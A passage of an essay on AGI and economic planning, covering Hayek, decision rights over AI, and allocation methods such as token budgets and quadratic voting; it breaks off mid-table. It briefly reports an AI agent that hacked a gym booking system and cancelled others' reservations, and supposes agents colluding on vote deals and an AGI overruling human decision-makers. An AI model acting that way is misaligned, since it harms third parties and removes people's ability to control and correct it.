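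Thinking Machines, an AI company, has used Hayek to argue for the opposite direction in its July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden. But a chef or shopkeeper has several changing goals and relies on know-how that outsiders can't see. The essay concludes that AI should be as widely distributed as this knowledge, with each organisation training and owning models suited to its own work. Its one business example is Toyota's 2014 decision to bring expert craftsmen back onto its production line.

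Thinking Machines builds tools for customising AI models, so the essay is partly a case for its own products. Its plan also has a problem, which follows from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. If a restaurant trains an AI model that captures some of its chef's tacit knowledge, anyone allowed to copy the model file could move that knowledge to a central system. Local training would keep decisions local only if the restaurant could keep control of its AI model.

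### Knowledge that appears when people choose

Even a central planner that could collect everything people know would fall short if some of the knowledge it needs does not exist yet. Hayek (1968), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He accepted that competition would be wasteful if somebody already knew all the data. A baker does not know whether people will buy rye bread at a given price until she tries to sell it, and her customers may not know either, in which case a planner has no answer to collect.

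Goldstein and Salib also distinguish aggregating information from eliciting it. Computers already help people aggregate information outside markets, and AI could do much more of this. They are less sure how AI would elicit preferences that people can't articulate. Markets reveal these preferences through what people choose when offered many products at different prices. Goldstein and Salib also mention a stronger view, which they trace to Hayek, that the relevant information consists of the choices people make when they face those prices.

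Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, base their case against AI planning on this. They argue that better computing cannot replace competition, because the knowledge a planner needs emerges only when people exchange property. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, they say that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and static conditions has solved the problem by hypothesis. The workshop example does this, since nobody in it invents a better chair or gets bored with lamps.

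Dapprich and Greenwood reply that computers can do more of this work than Boettke and Candela allow. Markets are supposed to identify which of the technically possible ways of making something are worth using, and an optimisation program can do that too. Suppose someone adds a second recipe for the same chair, using 2 hours and 1 unit of energy. At the original shadow prices, those inputs are worth 4 points and the chair only 3, so the program rejects the recipe. But the program can only sort the recipes it has, and somebody has to think of new ones and have a reason to try them. Dapprich and Greenwood agree that planning models have not settled how to motivate such people.

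AGI might weaken that objection, since it could invent and test thousands of chair joints without needing a share of the profits. It could learn a lot about wood and glue this way, but it would find it harder to learn whether people would rather have a better chair or a second lamp.

For consumer goods, Dapprich and Greenwood describe a system that does make people choose. Residents spend tokens that nobody can pass on as money. If lamps sell out, the planner raises their token price, and if lamps pile up, it lowers the price. It then makes more lamps if the price is high relative to the cost of production, and fewer if it is low. This is a serious answer to the discovery problem, although it relies on something close to a shop. It also uses recent purchases to set future production, so it can be slow to respond to a change in taste. Its supporters suggest using machine learning to forecast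 demand, but a forecast trained on past purchases may miss a new want.

Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, rejects the idea that simulated prices can replace market prices, which he thinks carry knowledge because they come from ownership, exchange, competition, profit and loss. He thinks AI will improve planning inside firms, platforms and governments, but he wants a competitive market around them. He also expects comprehensive planning to suffer from dishonest reports, people gaming its measures, surveillance and disputes about what the planner should maximise.

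The practical objections are more convincing than the general one. If knowledge counts as economic only when it comes from a market with private owners, then planners fail by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. But a town could run a token system and look for false reports and gamed measures. It might find that AI makes them easier to detect, or that residents' AI assistants are just as good at exaggerating.

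### Whether a planner could beat a market

Goldstein and Salib also make an argument from the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics that would apply even if AI could gather all the information it needed. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The first theorem states that, under certain assumptions, competitive markets reach such an outcome. The second states that, under suitable assumptions, markets can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if people start with the right distribution of wealth. So where markets do not fail, a planner cannot rearrange existing goods to benefit some people without harming others.

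This shows that a perfect planner could not do better than a perfect market by that standard, but not that the planner would do worse. Lange had started from a similar comparison, since earlier economists had shown that equations could also describe an efficient socialist economy. An argument for preferring the market has to rest on knowledge, incentives or innovation, which the theorems leave out.

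The assumptions are also a poor fit for the hypothetical town. Goldstein and Salib name four failures that seem most relevant to the far future:

- *Market concentration:* a dominant seller can raise its price and produce less. One AGI that runs every workshop has no competitors at all, so putting price tags on its products would not make the market competitive.
- *Externalities:* the price of the film would leave out the harm to the neighbour.
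- *Transaction costs:* people may miss a useful deal because it takes too much trouble to arrange.
- *Discounting the future:* people who do not expect to be alive may invest too little in benefits that arrive after their death.

Goldstein and Salib recognise that these failures are the crucial question, and they expect democratic governments to correct many of them, for example by breaking up monopolies. If that works, their argument supports a town with several competing AI producers. It gives little support to a single managing system, whether it charges prices or follows a plan.

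Efficiency is also a low standard. If one resident owned everything and didn't want to share, the result could still be Pareto efficient, because nobody else could gain without her losing something. Goldstein and Salib would address this with taxes and transfers, since an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A town that did so would have to decide how much to transfer, because the theorems do not determine the amount.

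### What a spoken request leaves out

Unlike earlier planners, an AGI that takes requests could let every resident describe what she wants in her own words, ask her questions, remember her previous orders and show her drawings. Someone who can't describe a comfortable chair may be able to choose one from twenty samples. This would help with the gathering problem, and might even help people discover what they like before anyone has built it.

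However, a request does not show what the person would give up to get the item. Suppose residents ask the workshop for 60 chairs and 40 lamps. Making them all would take 140 hours and 160 units of energy, but the workshop has only 100 hours and 110 units. It could make 40 chairs and 30 lamps, or 55 chairs and no lamps. Either plan would disappoint some people, and the requests alone don't show which would be better.

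The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the best alternative that someone gives up by making it. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on AI and planning, argues that non-market data lack this information and that only competitive bidding reveals it. "Only" seems too strong. The AGI could ask each person whether she would rather have a lamp now or a chair next month, watch what people do when they have to wait, or give them a limited number of tokens to spend. Each method would provide some evidence about what people would give up.

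What residents say they want is less reliable evidence when they don't have to pay for what they request. If the system serves urgent requests first, residents will learn to call everything urgent, and the honest ones will wait longest. A price discourages exaggeration because the person who names a high figure has to pay it. But her bid depends on how much money she has as well as how much she wants the item, so a rich resident may bid more for a fifth lamp than a poor one can bid for her first.

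For most requests this would hardly matter. If the workshop has enough hours and energy to make all 60 chairs and all 40 lamps, nobody needs to compare them, and at worst a misunderstanding means that somebody returns a chair. The missing information matters when one person's request displaces another's, as with the plot by the lake. Two applicants may both tell the AGI that they want the plot more than anything else. The AGI might predict quite accurately how much each would pay and how long each would be upset about losing, but the two predictions could favour different people, and someone would still have to decide which prediction should count.

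## Who holds the right to decide: a company, a state, the system itself or each person

A *decision right* is the recognised power to settle a question, including the power to overrule others on it. If an AGI recommends an applicant for a lakeside plot and the town council can reverse the recommendation, the council holds the right and the AGI is its adviser. The AGI would hold the right if it could overrule the council. Writers on AGI discuss four possible holders: the company that builds the system, a state, the system itself, and each person who uses it.

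### A company

Companies hold most of this power over AI today. They write documents describing how their models should behave and train the models to follow those documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes the company's assistant as a tool that should give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the higher level wins when two conflict. Neither users nor outside developers can override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb. But a user can generally get the model to make fun of him, because the policy against abuse has a lower authority level.

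Anthropic published a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. The company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each remain above the document that governs their models, because they can change it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's document, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that whoever sits at the top level can change the other rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he starts by asking how and when anyone will amend it. Amending a national constitution usually requires a demanding procedure, such as a referendum, but a company can rewrite its own document without one.

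The case for leaving the right with companies is practical. A developer knows its system better than outsiders do, can correct a bad rule quickly, and may lose customers to a rival if its rules are foolish. Competition restrains companies that offer chatbots, but it would do little to restrain a company that allocates the lakeside plot. Three AI companies could compete to design the house, but only one body can decide who gets the land. If that body were a company, it might choose the highest bidder or its oldest customer, and the losers could not get the same plot from a competitor.

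Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that a few people at a few companies should not make choices that could change everyone's life. They welcome companies' efforts to consult the public, but distinguish *democratic input*, which a company can ignore, from *democratic control*, which lets the public set the agenda, bind the decision-maker and replace it. They emphasise the agenda because a company that invites comments has already chosen the questions. For example, a company running the town might ask residents whether they want a house or a beach on the shore and follow the result, but never ask whether it may put a data centre there.

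Companies can reply that they have given their boards public duties. Lazar and Pascal doubt that a board can represent all the people AGI would affect. They also expect investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars to set the agenda whatever the company's legal structure. Their example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. This single case does not establish that boards will always lose such fights.

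Lazar and Pascal want strong democratic oversight of private developers, along with a capable public developer that works only for the public interest. But first, they want the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

### A state

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI could become far more powerful than everyone else and dominate the world. The project has to choose the constitution or specification that its AGI follows. By default, the project's governing board also settles unclear cases and approves changes, so the board ends up controlling the AGI.

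Forethought sees several risks if the project is a company. An AGI that obeys the chief executive probably makes that person an autocrat. If it obeys the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them. Even if the directors keep control, power lies with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power. Forethought considers democracy the best approach to political power tried so far.

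Forethought is tentative about its conclusions, and an intelligence explosion may never happen. But the point about corporate governance holds even if no company dominates the world. A company that decided who could build by the lake, which films could circulate and which bacteria were safe would be doing a council's job, but its shareholders, not the residents, could replace its directors.

The main danger of giving the right to a state is that it could become a monopoly with an army. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to become a world government, because the company's own state could seize control of it, while a government project has no stronger authority at home to stop it. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak acknowledges that Soviet spies were a real threat in the McCarthy period, as terrorists were when Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance, but he thinks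 neither threat justified the loss of freedom. He expects the risks of AI to tempt governments to restrict freedom in the same way.

Forethought proposes sharing control among several democratic governments, so that the others can oppose any member that becomes authoritarian. Larger countries would have more votes, but each country's number would be fixed, because a country that could rapidly create digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would then negotiate a new one, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very disproportionate as populations change.

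This coalition would leave out most of the world. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The arithmetic is right, but counting in orders of magnitude gives the step from one person to ten the same weight as the step from 800 million to eight billion, which brings in 7.2 billion people. The argument therefore supports rejecting autocracy more than it supports excluding most countries. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

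State control of the lakeside plot could look much like ordinary planning today. An elected council would hear the applicants and publish its reasons, a court could correct it, and voters could replace it. But this council would also control the only builder, workshop and media studio, so a resident who campaigned against it would depend on it for her boiler and her campaign films. She would need a court that the council could not instruct, and preferably a second producer.

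### The system itself

Giving the AGI the right to decide would take decisions away from both shareholders and politicians. Lazar and Pascal oppose the idea but explain its appeal. If an AGI is better than most humans at all cognitive tasks, it is probably also better at designing, carrying out and enforcing rules. People would then have a strong reason to let it govern schools, workplaces and public agencies, and later to let it choose which goals to pursue. A defender could add that it has no relatives to favor and can listen to every applicant for as long as necessary. Amodei's secondary economy, in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans, would be one version of this arrangement.

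Barak sees that scheme as a benevolent dictatorship and compares the AI to a parent who provides for its children and decides how to reward or punish them. He argues that an AI model cannot replace the democratic process, however good its personality is. He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been "saints or geniuses".

He also asks who would rule what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, the company that owns it or the AI itself. If the company can retrain the AI whenever it makes an unwelcome decision, the company still holds the right to decide, and the AI's apparent independence only makes this harder to see.

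A defender of the benevolent manager could argue that people already accept decisions by doctors and judges without voting on each one, and might accept an AGI whose record was better than any council's. But a patient can change doctors, and a legislature can change the law that a judge applies. If residents could dismiss the AGI or rewrite its instructions, they would hold the final right to decide, even if they let it decide most cases. A legislature can similarly let a central bank set interest rates and take the power back later.

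Suppose the AGI gives the plot to the woman who wants a room for her mother, and explains how much it expects each applicant to benefit. Another applicant, who has waited twenty years for a place by the lake, may believe every prediction and still think that waiting should count for more. If the AGI holds the right to decide, that applicant can argue with it but cannot take the dispute to anyone else.

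### Each person

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, wants individuals to direct AI rather than a single decision-maker. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wanted each person to have a superintelligence, meaning an AI beyond human ability, and to direct it towards their own aims. He rejected a future in which central systems automate all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output".

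His much longer essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, gives two main reasons. The first is that people disagree about what makes a good life, so he thinks each should decide what matters in their own. The second is that a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. The second reason is true, but it also applies to any town council, so it is an argument against central decisions in general more than against AI.

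Zuckerberg's other reason is that people with similar tools can check one another. A person who had the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases she deserved to lose, but he argues that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one.

This works well for the bookshelf and the birthday game, which hardly affect anyone else. The lawyer example also shows its limit, because two brilliant lawyers still need a judge and a law that neither client wrote. The applicants' agents could make equally good cases for the lakeside plot and might reach a deal. If they didn't, the town would still need an auction, a lottery or a court, and someone would have to choose which.

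Agents can also harm other people while helping their users. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and cancelled other people's reservations. This is only an anecdote, but places in a gym class are rival goods, like the plot.

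Critics have focused on who would own the machines. Jeremy Daly, on his blog, calls Zuckerberg's offer "a terminal to the king's computer". TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* finds a contradiction between his attack on centralised AI and the leading role he gives Meta. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* raises the concern that an agent involved in people's health, money and relationships could collect their data and make them dependent on Meta.

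The details of Zuckerberg's plan support the critics' point about ownership. Meta would offer free versions and auction extra computing power, which he says would direct it to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids depend on wealth as well as need. He also thinks that once AI can improve itself, companies must use a lot of computing power for that purpose or fall behind. He wants a large majority of computing power to go towards people's own goals. Each person would direct an agent, but the companies would decide how much computing power to make available to the public.

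Zuckerberg agrees that he should not be the only decision-maker. Meta is giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. As he describes it, this power does not cover the auction or the division of computing power. He also calls Meta "founder-controlled", so the board's independence may depend partly on him.

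Zuckerberg's promise to release some open-source models is a better answer. A resident with her own copy of a model can keep using it even if Meta changes its policy, although she still needs a computer to run it and materials to build with. Daly also thinks Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits and make companies liable for harm, whoever owns the machines.

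### Owning, receiving income and deciding

Many proposals for sharing the benefits of AI concern ownership, which can mean a legal share in the company, a regular payment from its profits or a vote on what it does. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a planning officer can refuse permission for a house on land she doesn't own, and a pensioner can receive income from a fund without any say in the companies it invests in.

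OpenAI's structure shows how far ownership and control can differ. A nonprofit foundation owns 26 per cent of the company but has legal control over the business, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). By contrast, the United States government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of its common stock and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

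In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a *public wealth fund* that would hold assets for all citizens. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The passage on the fund does not mention voting rights. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists public input and corporate governance as separate ideas, so OpenAI does address control, but not as part of the dividend.

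By July, the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had offered the American government 5 per cent of the company through such a fund. The Next Web valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation. Other AI companies might give up similar stakes, though none had agreed. Nobody had settled what voting rights the shares would carry.

Even shares without votes could affect decisions. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A regulator that loses money when it blocks a product has a reason to let it through. Likewise, if the town paid its council from the managing system's profits, residents would have reason to worry that the council would be too lenient when it checked home-made bacteria.

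Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income and control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would pay the tax with half of their stock. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. This is about right for a $7 trillion fund, since 5 per cent of that is $350 billion and the country has roughly 340 million people.

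In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes that a seven-member commission use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public and push for policies that help it. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders also calls for equal government representation on each company's board. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any motion that needed a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

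Columbia Gorge News reported that Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said Sanders "wants political control" over AI companies. That is a fair description of the bill, and Sanders would probably consider it an advantage. It is less clear whether this control would be democratic, because voters could replace the commissioners only indirectly, through the president and Congress, and the bill would strengthen the federal government as well as the public. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

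Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, complains that all such proposals leave the shares with the government and that none explains how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive any money. This is too harsh on Sanders, who proposes a direct payment, but Stanford is right that Sanders's bill would not give individuals their own shares.

A town could give each of its 100,000 residents one share in the company that runs the managing system, with one vote and an equal part of the profits. That would combine ownership, income and control. But if residents could sell their shares, one rich person could buy 50,001 of them and outvote everyone else. If they could sell only the right to the income, the votes would stay with the residents. If the shares carried no votes, everyone could receive a generous dividend while the company gave a lakeside plot to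 anyone it liked.

### Different holders at different levels

A company, a state, the system itself and each person can share the right to decide, because basic rules, priorities and single requests can each have a different holder. AI assistants already work this way to some extent. OpenAI writes the hard rules, and users choose much of what happens within them. Zuckerberg's plan would divide the power differently, and a town could choose another combination.

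| Level | AI assistants now | Zuckerberg's plan | One possible mix for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | The company, within the law | The law, and safety criteria that Meta's board approves | The residents |
| Priorities | The company divides its computing power | Companies set the public's share, and an auction divides the paid part | An elected council |
| Single requests | The user, unless a hard rule applies | Each person, through an agent | Each person for a bookshelf, the managing system for routine checks, a court for disputes |

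In the town's version, the residents could ban any building that would pollute the lake. The council could then choose between private houses and a public beach. If it chose a house, the managing system would check the drains, a lottery could pick the applicant, and the winner would decide how wide to make the doors. A company might own all the machines and earn a fee for the work without having the right to make any of these decisions.

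This mix would give the managing system less power than the plain proposal does, but only if each question reached whoever has the right to decide it. Someone may ask only for a house on the lakeside plot, but granting the request also settles whether the town can have a beach. If the managing system sorts the requests and treats this one as routine, the council may not learn of it until the foundations are laid. The town would therefore also have to decide who assigns each question to a level, and let a resident who disagrees take the question to the council before building starts.

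## Dividing scarce capacity by budget, vote or plan

If the question about the shore reaches the council or the residents, they still need a procedure for settling it. They also need one for every other priority, such as how to divide workshop hours between a clinic and private boats, which buildings get electricity on a windless day, and how much computing to take from the film studio for medical research. Most of the available procedures are older than AI, and researchers and city governments have tried some of them.

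### Equal budgets of tokens

The town could give everyone the same share. If the workshops have a million spare hours a year, each of the 100,000 residents would get ten tokens, each good for one hour. A bookshelf might use a tenth of a token and a small sailing boat sixteen. Tokens would expire at the end of the year to prevent hoarding, and no official would have to judge whether anyone deserved a boat.

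But with ten workshop tokens a year, nobody could ever have the boat. Suppose each resident also gets ten computing tokens, and a man who has no use for the workshop wants to make an animated film that needs sixteen. If he swaps six workshop tokens for six computing tokens from someone who wants the boat, both get what they want and nobody else loses anything. A ban on trade would forbid this swap, and it would also be hard to enforce, because the film-maker could order part of the boat in his own name as a favour.

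Letting residents trade tokens brings prices back. If far more residents want boats than films, those who want boats will offer two computing tokens for one workshop token, then three. That exchange rate is a price, and it serves much the same purpose as the shadow prices a planner would compute. As in other markets, a resident who is impatient or bad at bargaining might trade away her whole year's tokens for too little in January and have nothing left by spring.

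Defenders of trade could answer that unequal wealth caused the trouble, and that prices do little harm when everyone starts each year with the same number of tokens. This is a good answer for boats and films, provided the town stops residents from selling tokens for cash. Otherwise, rich people could buy up the workshop hours.

The town could auction indivisible things, such as a year's use of the boathouse, for tokens. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of how AI can help design economic rules, explains why the payment rule matters. If the winner pays her own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the boathouse is worth to them. If she pays the second-highest bid, she does best by bidding what it is worth to her. For example, if it is worth seven tokens to her and the next bid is five, she pays five whether she bids six or seven. But if someone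 else had bid six and a half, she would have lost by bidding six.

In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed that workers earn one token for each hour of work, less tax. As in the system that Dapprich and Greenwood describe, nobody could pass the tokens on. Paying by the hour ties what people take to what they contribute, but it stops working if AGI does nearly all the work, because hardly anyone would earn tokens. The town could instead give tokens to everyone, but it would then have to decide how many to give a child, or a resident who needs more of everything because of an illness.

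Tokens are also a poor way to allocate capacity to a clinic. A resident who contributes all ten of hers barely improves the chance that it gets built, and she can use it anyway if others contribute enough. If everyone reasons like this, the town gets many boats but no clinic. So the town has to set some capacity aside before it hands out tokens, and decide collectively how to use that capacity.

### Participatory budgeting

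In participatory budgeting, a government sets aside part of its budget, residents propose projects, officials estimate the costs and residents choose which projects to fund. The best-known programme began in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, in 1989. Each year, residents met to rank their neighbourhoods' needs and elect delegates, who divided the investment budget using a formula that favoured poorer districts. A World Bank case study reported that the share of households with water and sewer connections rose from 75 per cent in 1988 to 98 per cent in 1997.

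One city's before-and-after figures are weak evidence, since Brazilian cities also received more tax revenue in those years. The economist Sónia Gonçalves's 2014 comparison of Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004 provides better evidence. Municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and their infant mortality fell. Some doubt remains about whether participatory budgeting caused these changes, because keen mayors may have adopted it and improved sanitation for the same reasons. The programme also depended on whoever governed the city. A new administration in Porto Alegre suspended it in 2017, which suggests that after nearly thirty years it was still closer to democratic input than to democratic control.

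A simple vote on projects can also leave a large minority with nothing. Suppose 60 people live in the north of a district and 40 in the south. They have 100 workshop hours to divide, and every project takes 30. The northerners all vote for three playgrounds, and the southerners all vote for a library. If officials approve the projects with the most votes first, the playgrounds use 90 hours, and the 10 left are too few to build the library.

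A newer rule, the *method of equal shares*, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here one hour. A project goes ahead only if its supporters can cover it together from their shares. Each northerner puts half an hour toward each of the two playgrounds, which uses up their share. Each southerner puts three-quarters of an hour toward the library. The district still uses 90 hours, but both groups get something.

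*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends this approach to residents who meet over several sessions to divide shared funds. Its algorithm combines their individual votes with the decisions of their discussion groups, then produces receipts that let participants inspect the result the same day. The method was developed partly because long ballots overwhelm people, which would be a serious problem in a town whose residents make 100,000 requests a day. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) uses AI to design the budgeting rules.

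### Quadratic voting

Ordinary votes don't show how much people care. A resident who needs the clinic every week counts for as much as one who mildly prefers a park. *Quadratic voting*, which the economist Glen Weyl has done most to promote, gives everyone the same number of credits to spend across many issues and charges *n*² credits for *n* votes on any one of them. A resident with 100 credits could buy:

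- 10 votes on one issue, for 100 credits
- 8 votes on one issue and 6 on another, for 64 + 36 = 100 credits
- 5 votes on each of four issues, for 4 × 25 = 100 credits

The square makes each extra vote cost more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the tenth 19. If votes cost one credit each, a resident who cared twice as much about the clinic as about the park would do best to spend everything on the clinic. With quadratic costs, she stops buying clinic votes when the next one costs about twice as much as the next park vote. She ends up with about 9 votes for the clinic and 4 for the park, roughly in proportion to how much she cares. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method to rank bills competing for money, with 100 tokens for each legislator.

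The rule rewards people who trade votes. Suppose ten friends each have a favourite project. If each spends all 100 of her credits on her own project, every project gets 10 votes. If each instead buys 3 votes for every one of the ten projects, she spends only 90 credits and every project gets 30 votes. One person with ten false accounts could get the same result alone.

A town can check identities, and a secret ballot makes it hard to know whether a friend voted as she promised. But residents might let AI agents vote for them, and agents that can show one another how they voted could arrange and enforce such deals with very little effort. Even among honest voters, someone who cares desperately about every issue looks the same as someone who cares slightly about every issue, because both have 100 credits.

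### Planning in rounds

Participatory budgeting and quadratic voting divide a sum that someone has already set aside. The activist Michael Albert and the economist Robin Hahnel wanted the public to plan the whole economy. Their 1991 book *The Political Economy of Participatory Economics* proposes an alternative to markets and central planning, although they acknowledge that most economists think there is none.

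Participatory Economics' *Participatory Planning*, a guide by supporters of the scheme, describes how it works. Every worker belongs to a council at work and every household to a council in its neighbourhood. Once a year, they make a plan in repeated rounds:

1. A facilitation board announces a price for everything, which estimates what it costs society to make or use, including the damage from pollution.
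2. Neighbourhood councils propose what they want to consume, and work councils propose what they will make and what they need to make it.
3. The board corrects the prices by trial and error, as in Lange's scheme, and everyone revises their proposals.

Councils also vote on one another's proposals. If a workshop offers goods worth 120 and needs inputs that cost 100, the others should approve its proposal because the benefits exceed the costs. A neighbourhood may consume more than average only if its members put more effort than average into their work or have special needs. If a proposal is voted down, only the council that made it may rewrite it. In a town where AGI does the work, effort ratings would have the same problem as labour tokens.

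The obvious worry is that this would take too long. *Computer Simulations of Participatory Planning* tested how many rounds a plan would need in an economy with 30,000 neighbourhood councils and 30,000 work councils. At 1,000 people per neighbourhood council, that represents 30 million people. The economy had 100 kinds each of private goods, public goods, intermediate goods, machines, labour and natural resources. If demand for a good differed from supply by 10 per cent, its price moved by 10 per cent. Each of the 40 runs stopped when supply and demand for every good were within 5 per cent of each other.

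| Starting prices | Allowed gap between supply and demand | Rounds needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prices equal | 5 per cent | 11 to 13 | 11.85 |
| All prices equal | 3 per cent | 18 to 22 | 19.2 |
| Last year's, after changes in tastes and technology | 5 per cent | 5 to 8 | 6.575 |

The figure of six or seven rounds a year comes from a simulation run under easy conditions. In every round, each council solved its own problem perfectly and reported the answer honestly. Every neighbourhood had the same income, and there were only 100 kinds of private goods, far fewer than a real shop sells. Every workshop also faced diminishing returns, so doubling its inputs less than doubled its output. Automated production often has increasing returns. For example, a studio that has made one film can make a million copies for almost nothing. The researchers call the results preliminary.

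Albert and Hahnel, in *Looking Forward*, admitted that outside simplified models, fixing one shortage can make another worse. They thought only flexible rules and experienced boards could remedy this. The guide, however, gives the board no discretion and suggests that an algorithm could replace its staff. In the town, that algorithm would presumably be the managing system. If it could also decide when to bend the rules, it would have some power over the plan that no council had voted to give it.

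Other critics doubt that households can say in advance what they will want. David Schweickart ridiculed the idea in a 2006 review titled "Nonsense on Stilts", as Hahnel recalls in a reply to Erik Olin Wright. Wright asked whether the changes people make during the year would amount to a market. Participatory Economics answers that households only need to estimate broad categories such as shoes or bicycles, starting from last year's list, and that an electronic card could track what they actually take. An AI assistant could make this almost effortless. But if most people accept whatever list their assistant suggests, the plan will reflect the assistant's forecasts more than their own wishes.

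Even a modest effort can discourage people from participating. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 76 groups of five people played a game for 25 rounds. Each round, players received 10 units of money and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled. In some groups, the pool was shared equally. In others, players voted on whether to favour high contributors, favour low contributors or share equally.

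Voting increased contributions from an average of 3.88 units without a vote to 6.99 with a free vote and 5.12 with a vote that cost 3 units. Charging for the vote raised the share of people who abstained from 2.4 to 40 per cent. In groups where some voted and others abstained, the abstainers earned more because they benefited from the voting without paying for it. Planning meetings would take up residents' evenings rather than their money, so the numbers may not carry over, but each resident would still have an incentive to leave the planning to her neighbours.

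The economic historian Aaron Benanav has a different complaint about plans that give everything a single price, which is that they let planners hide a political choice inside a formula. *Beyond Capitalism*, his two-part essay published in New Left Review in 2025, argues for a "multi-criterial" economy that pursues several goals at once, such as efficiency, good work and a healthy environment. Democratic bodies would compare investments on each criterion separately and argue openly about the trade-offs. But if one clinic design saves more energy and another is more pleasant to work in, people still have to vote on which to build, because the criteria don't determine how much each goal should count.

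### Managing a commons

People who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal have sometimes managed it for centuries without either a market or a central plan. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and found eight principles that the lasting ones tended to follow:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people may take matches what they put in.
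3. Most users can help to change the rules.
4. The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Higher authorities let users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with some control over its own affairs.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a farmer could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check that he kept to this limit, and nobody had to calculate what the grass was worth.

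A street in the town could run a shared battery this way. It is harder to see how 100,000 people could run a data centre like this, since the largest groups in Ostrom's main cases had about 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource and so had good reason to look after it. The usual reply is her eighth principle, under which streets could manage their own shares and send delegates to a town body. Monitoring, her fourth principle, is a bigger problem, because only the managing system would have the meters that show who used how much computing. Villagers can count cows, but residents could not check the system's figures without meters of their own.

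### When a vote has no winner

Almost all these methods end in a vote somewhere, and every vote among three or more options faces a difficulty that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose the town has enough workshop time for a clinic, a park or a film studio, and three equally large groups rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
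| Group A | Clinic | Park | Studio |
| Group B | Park | Studio | Clinic |
| Group C | Studio | Clinic | Park |

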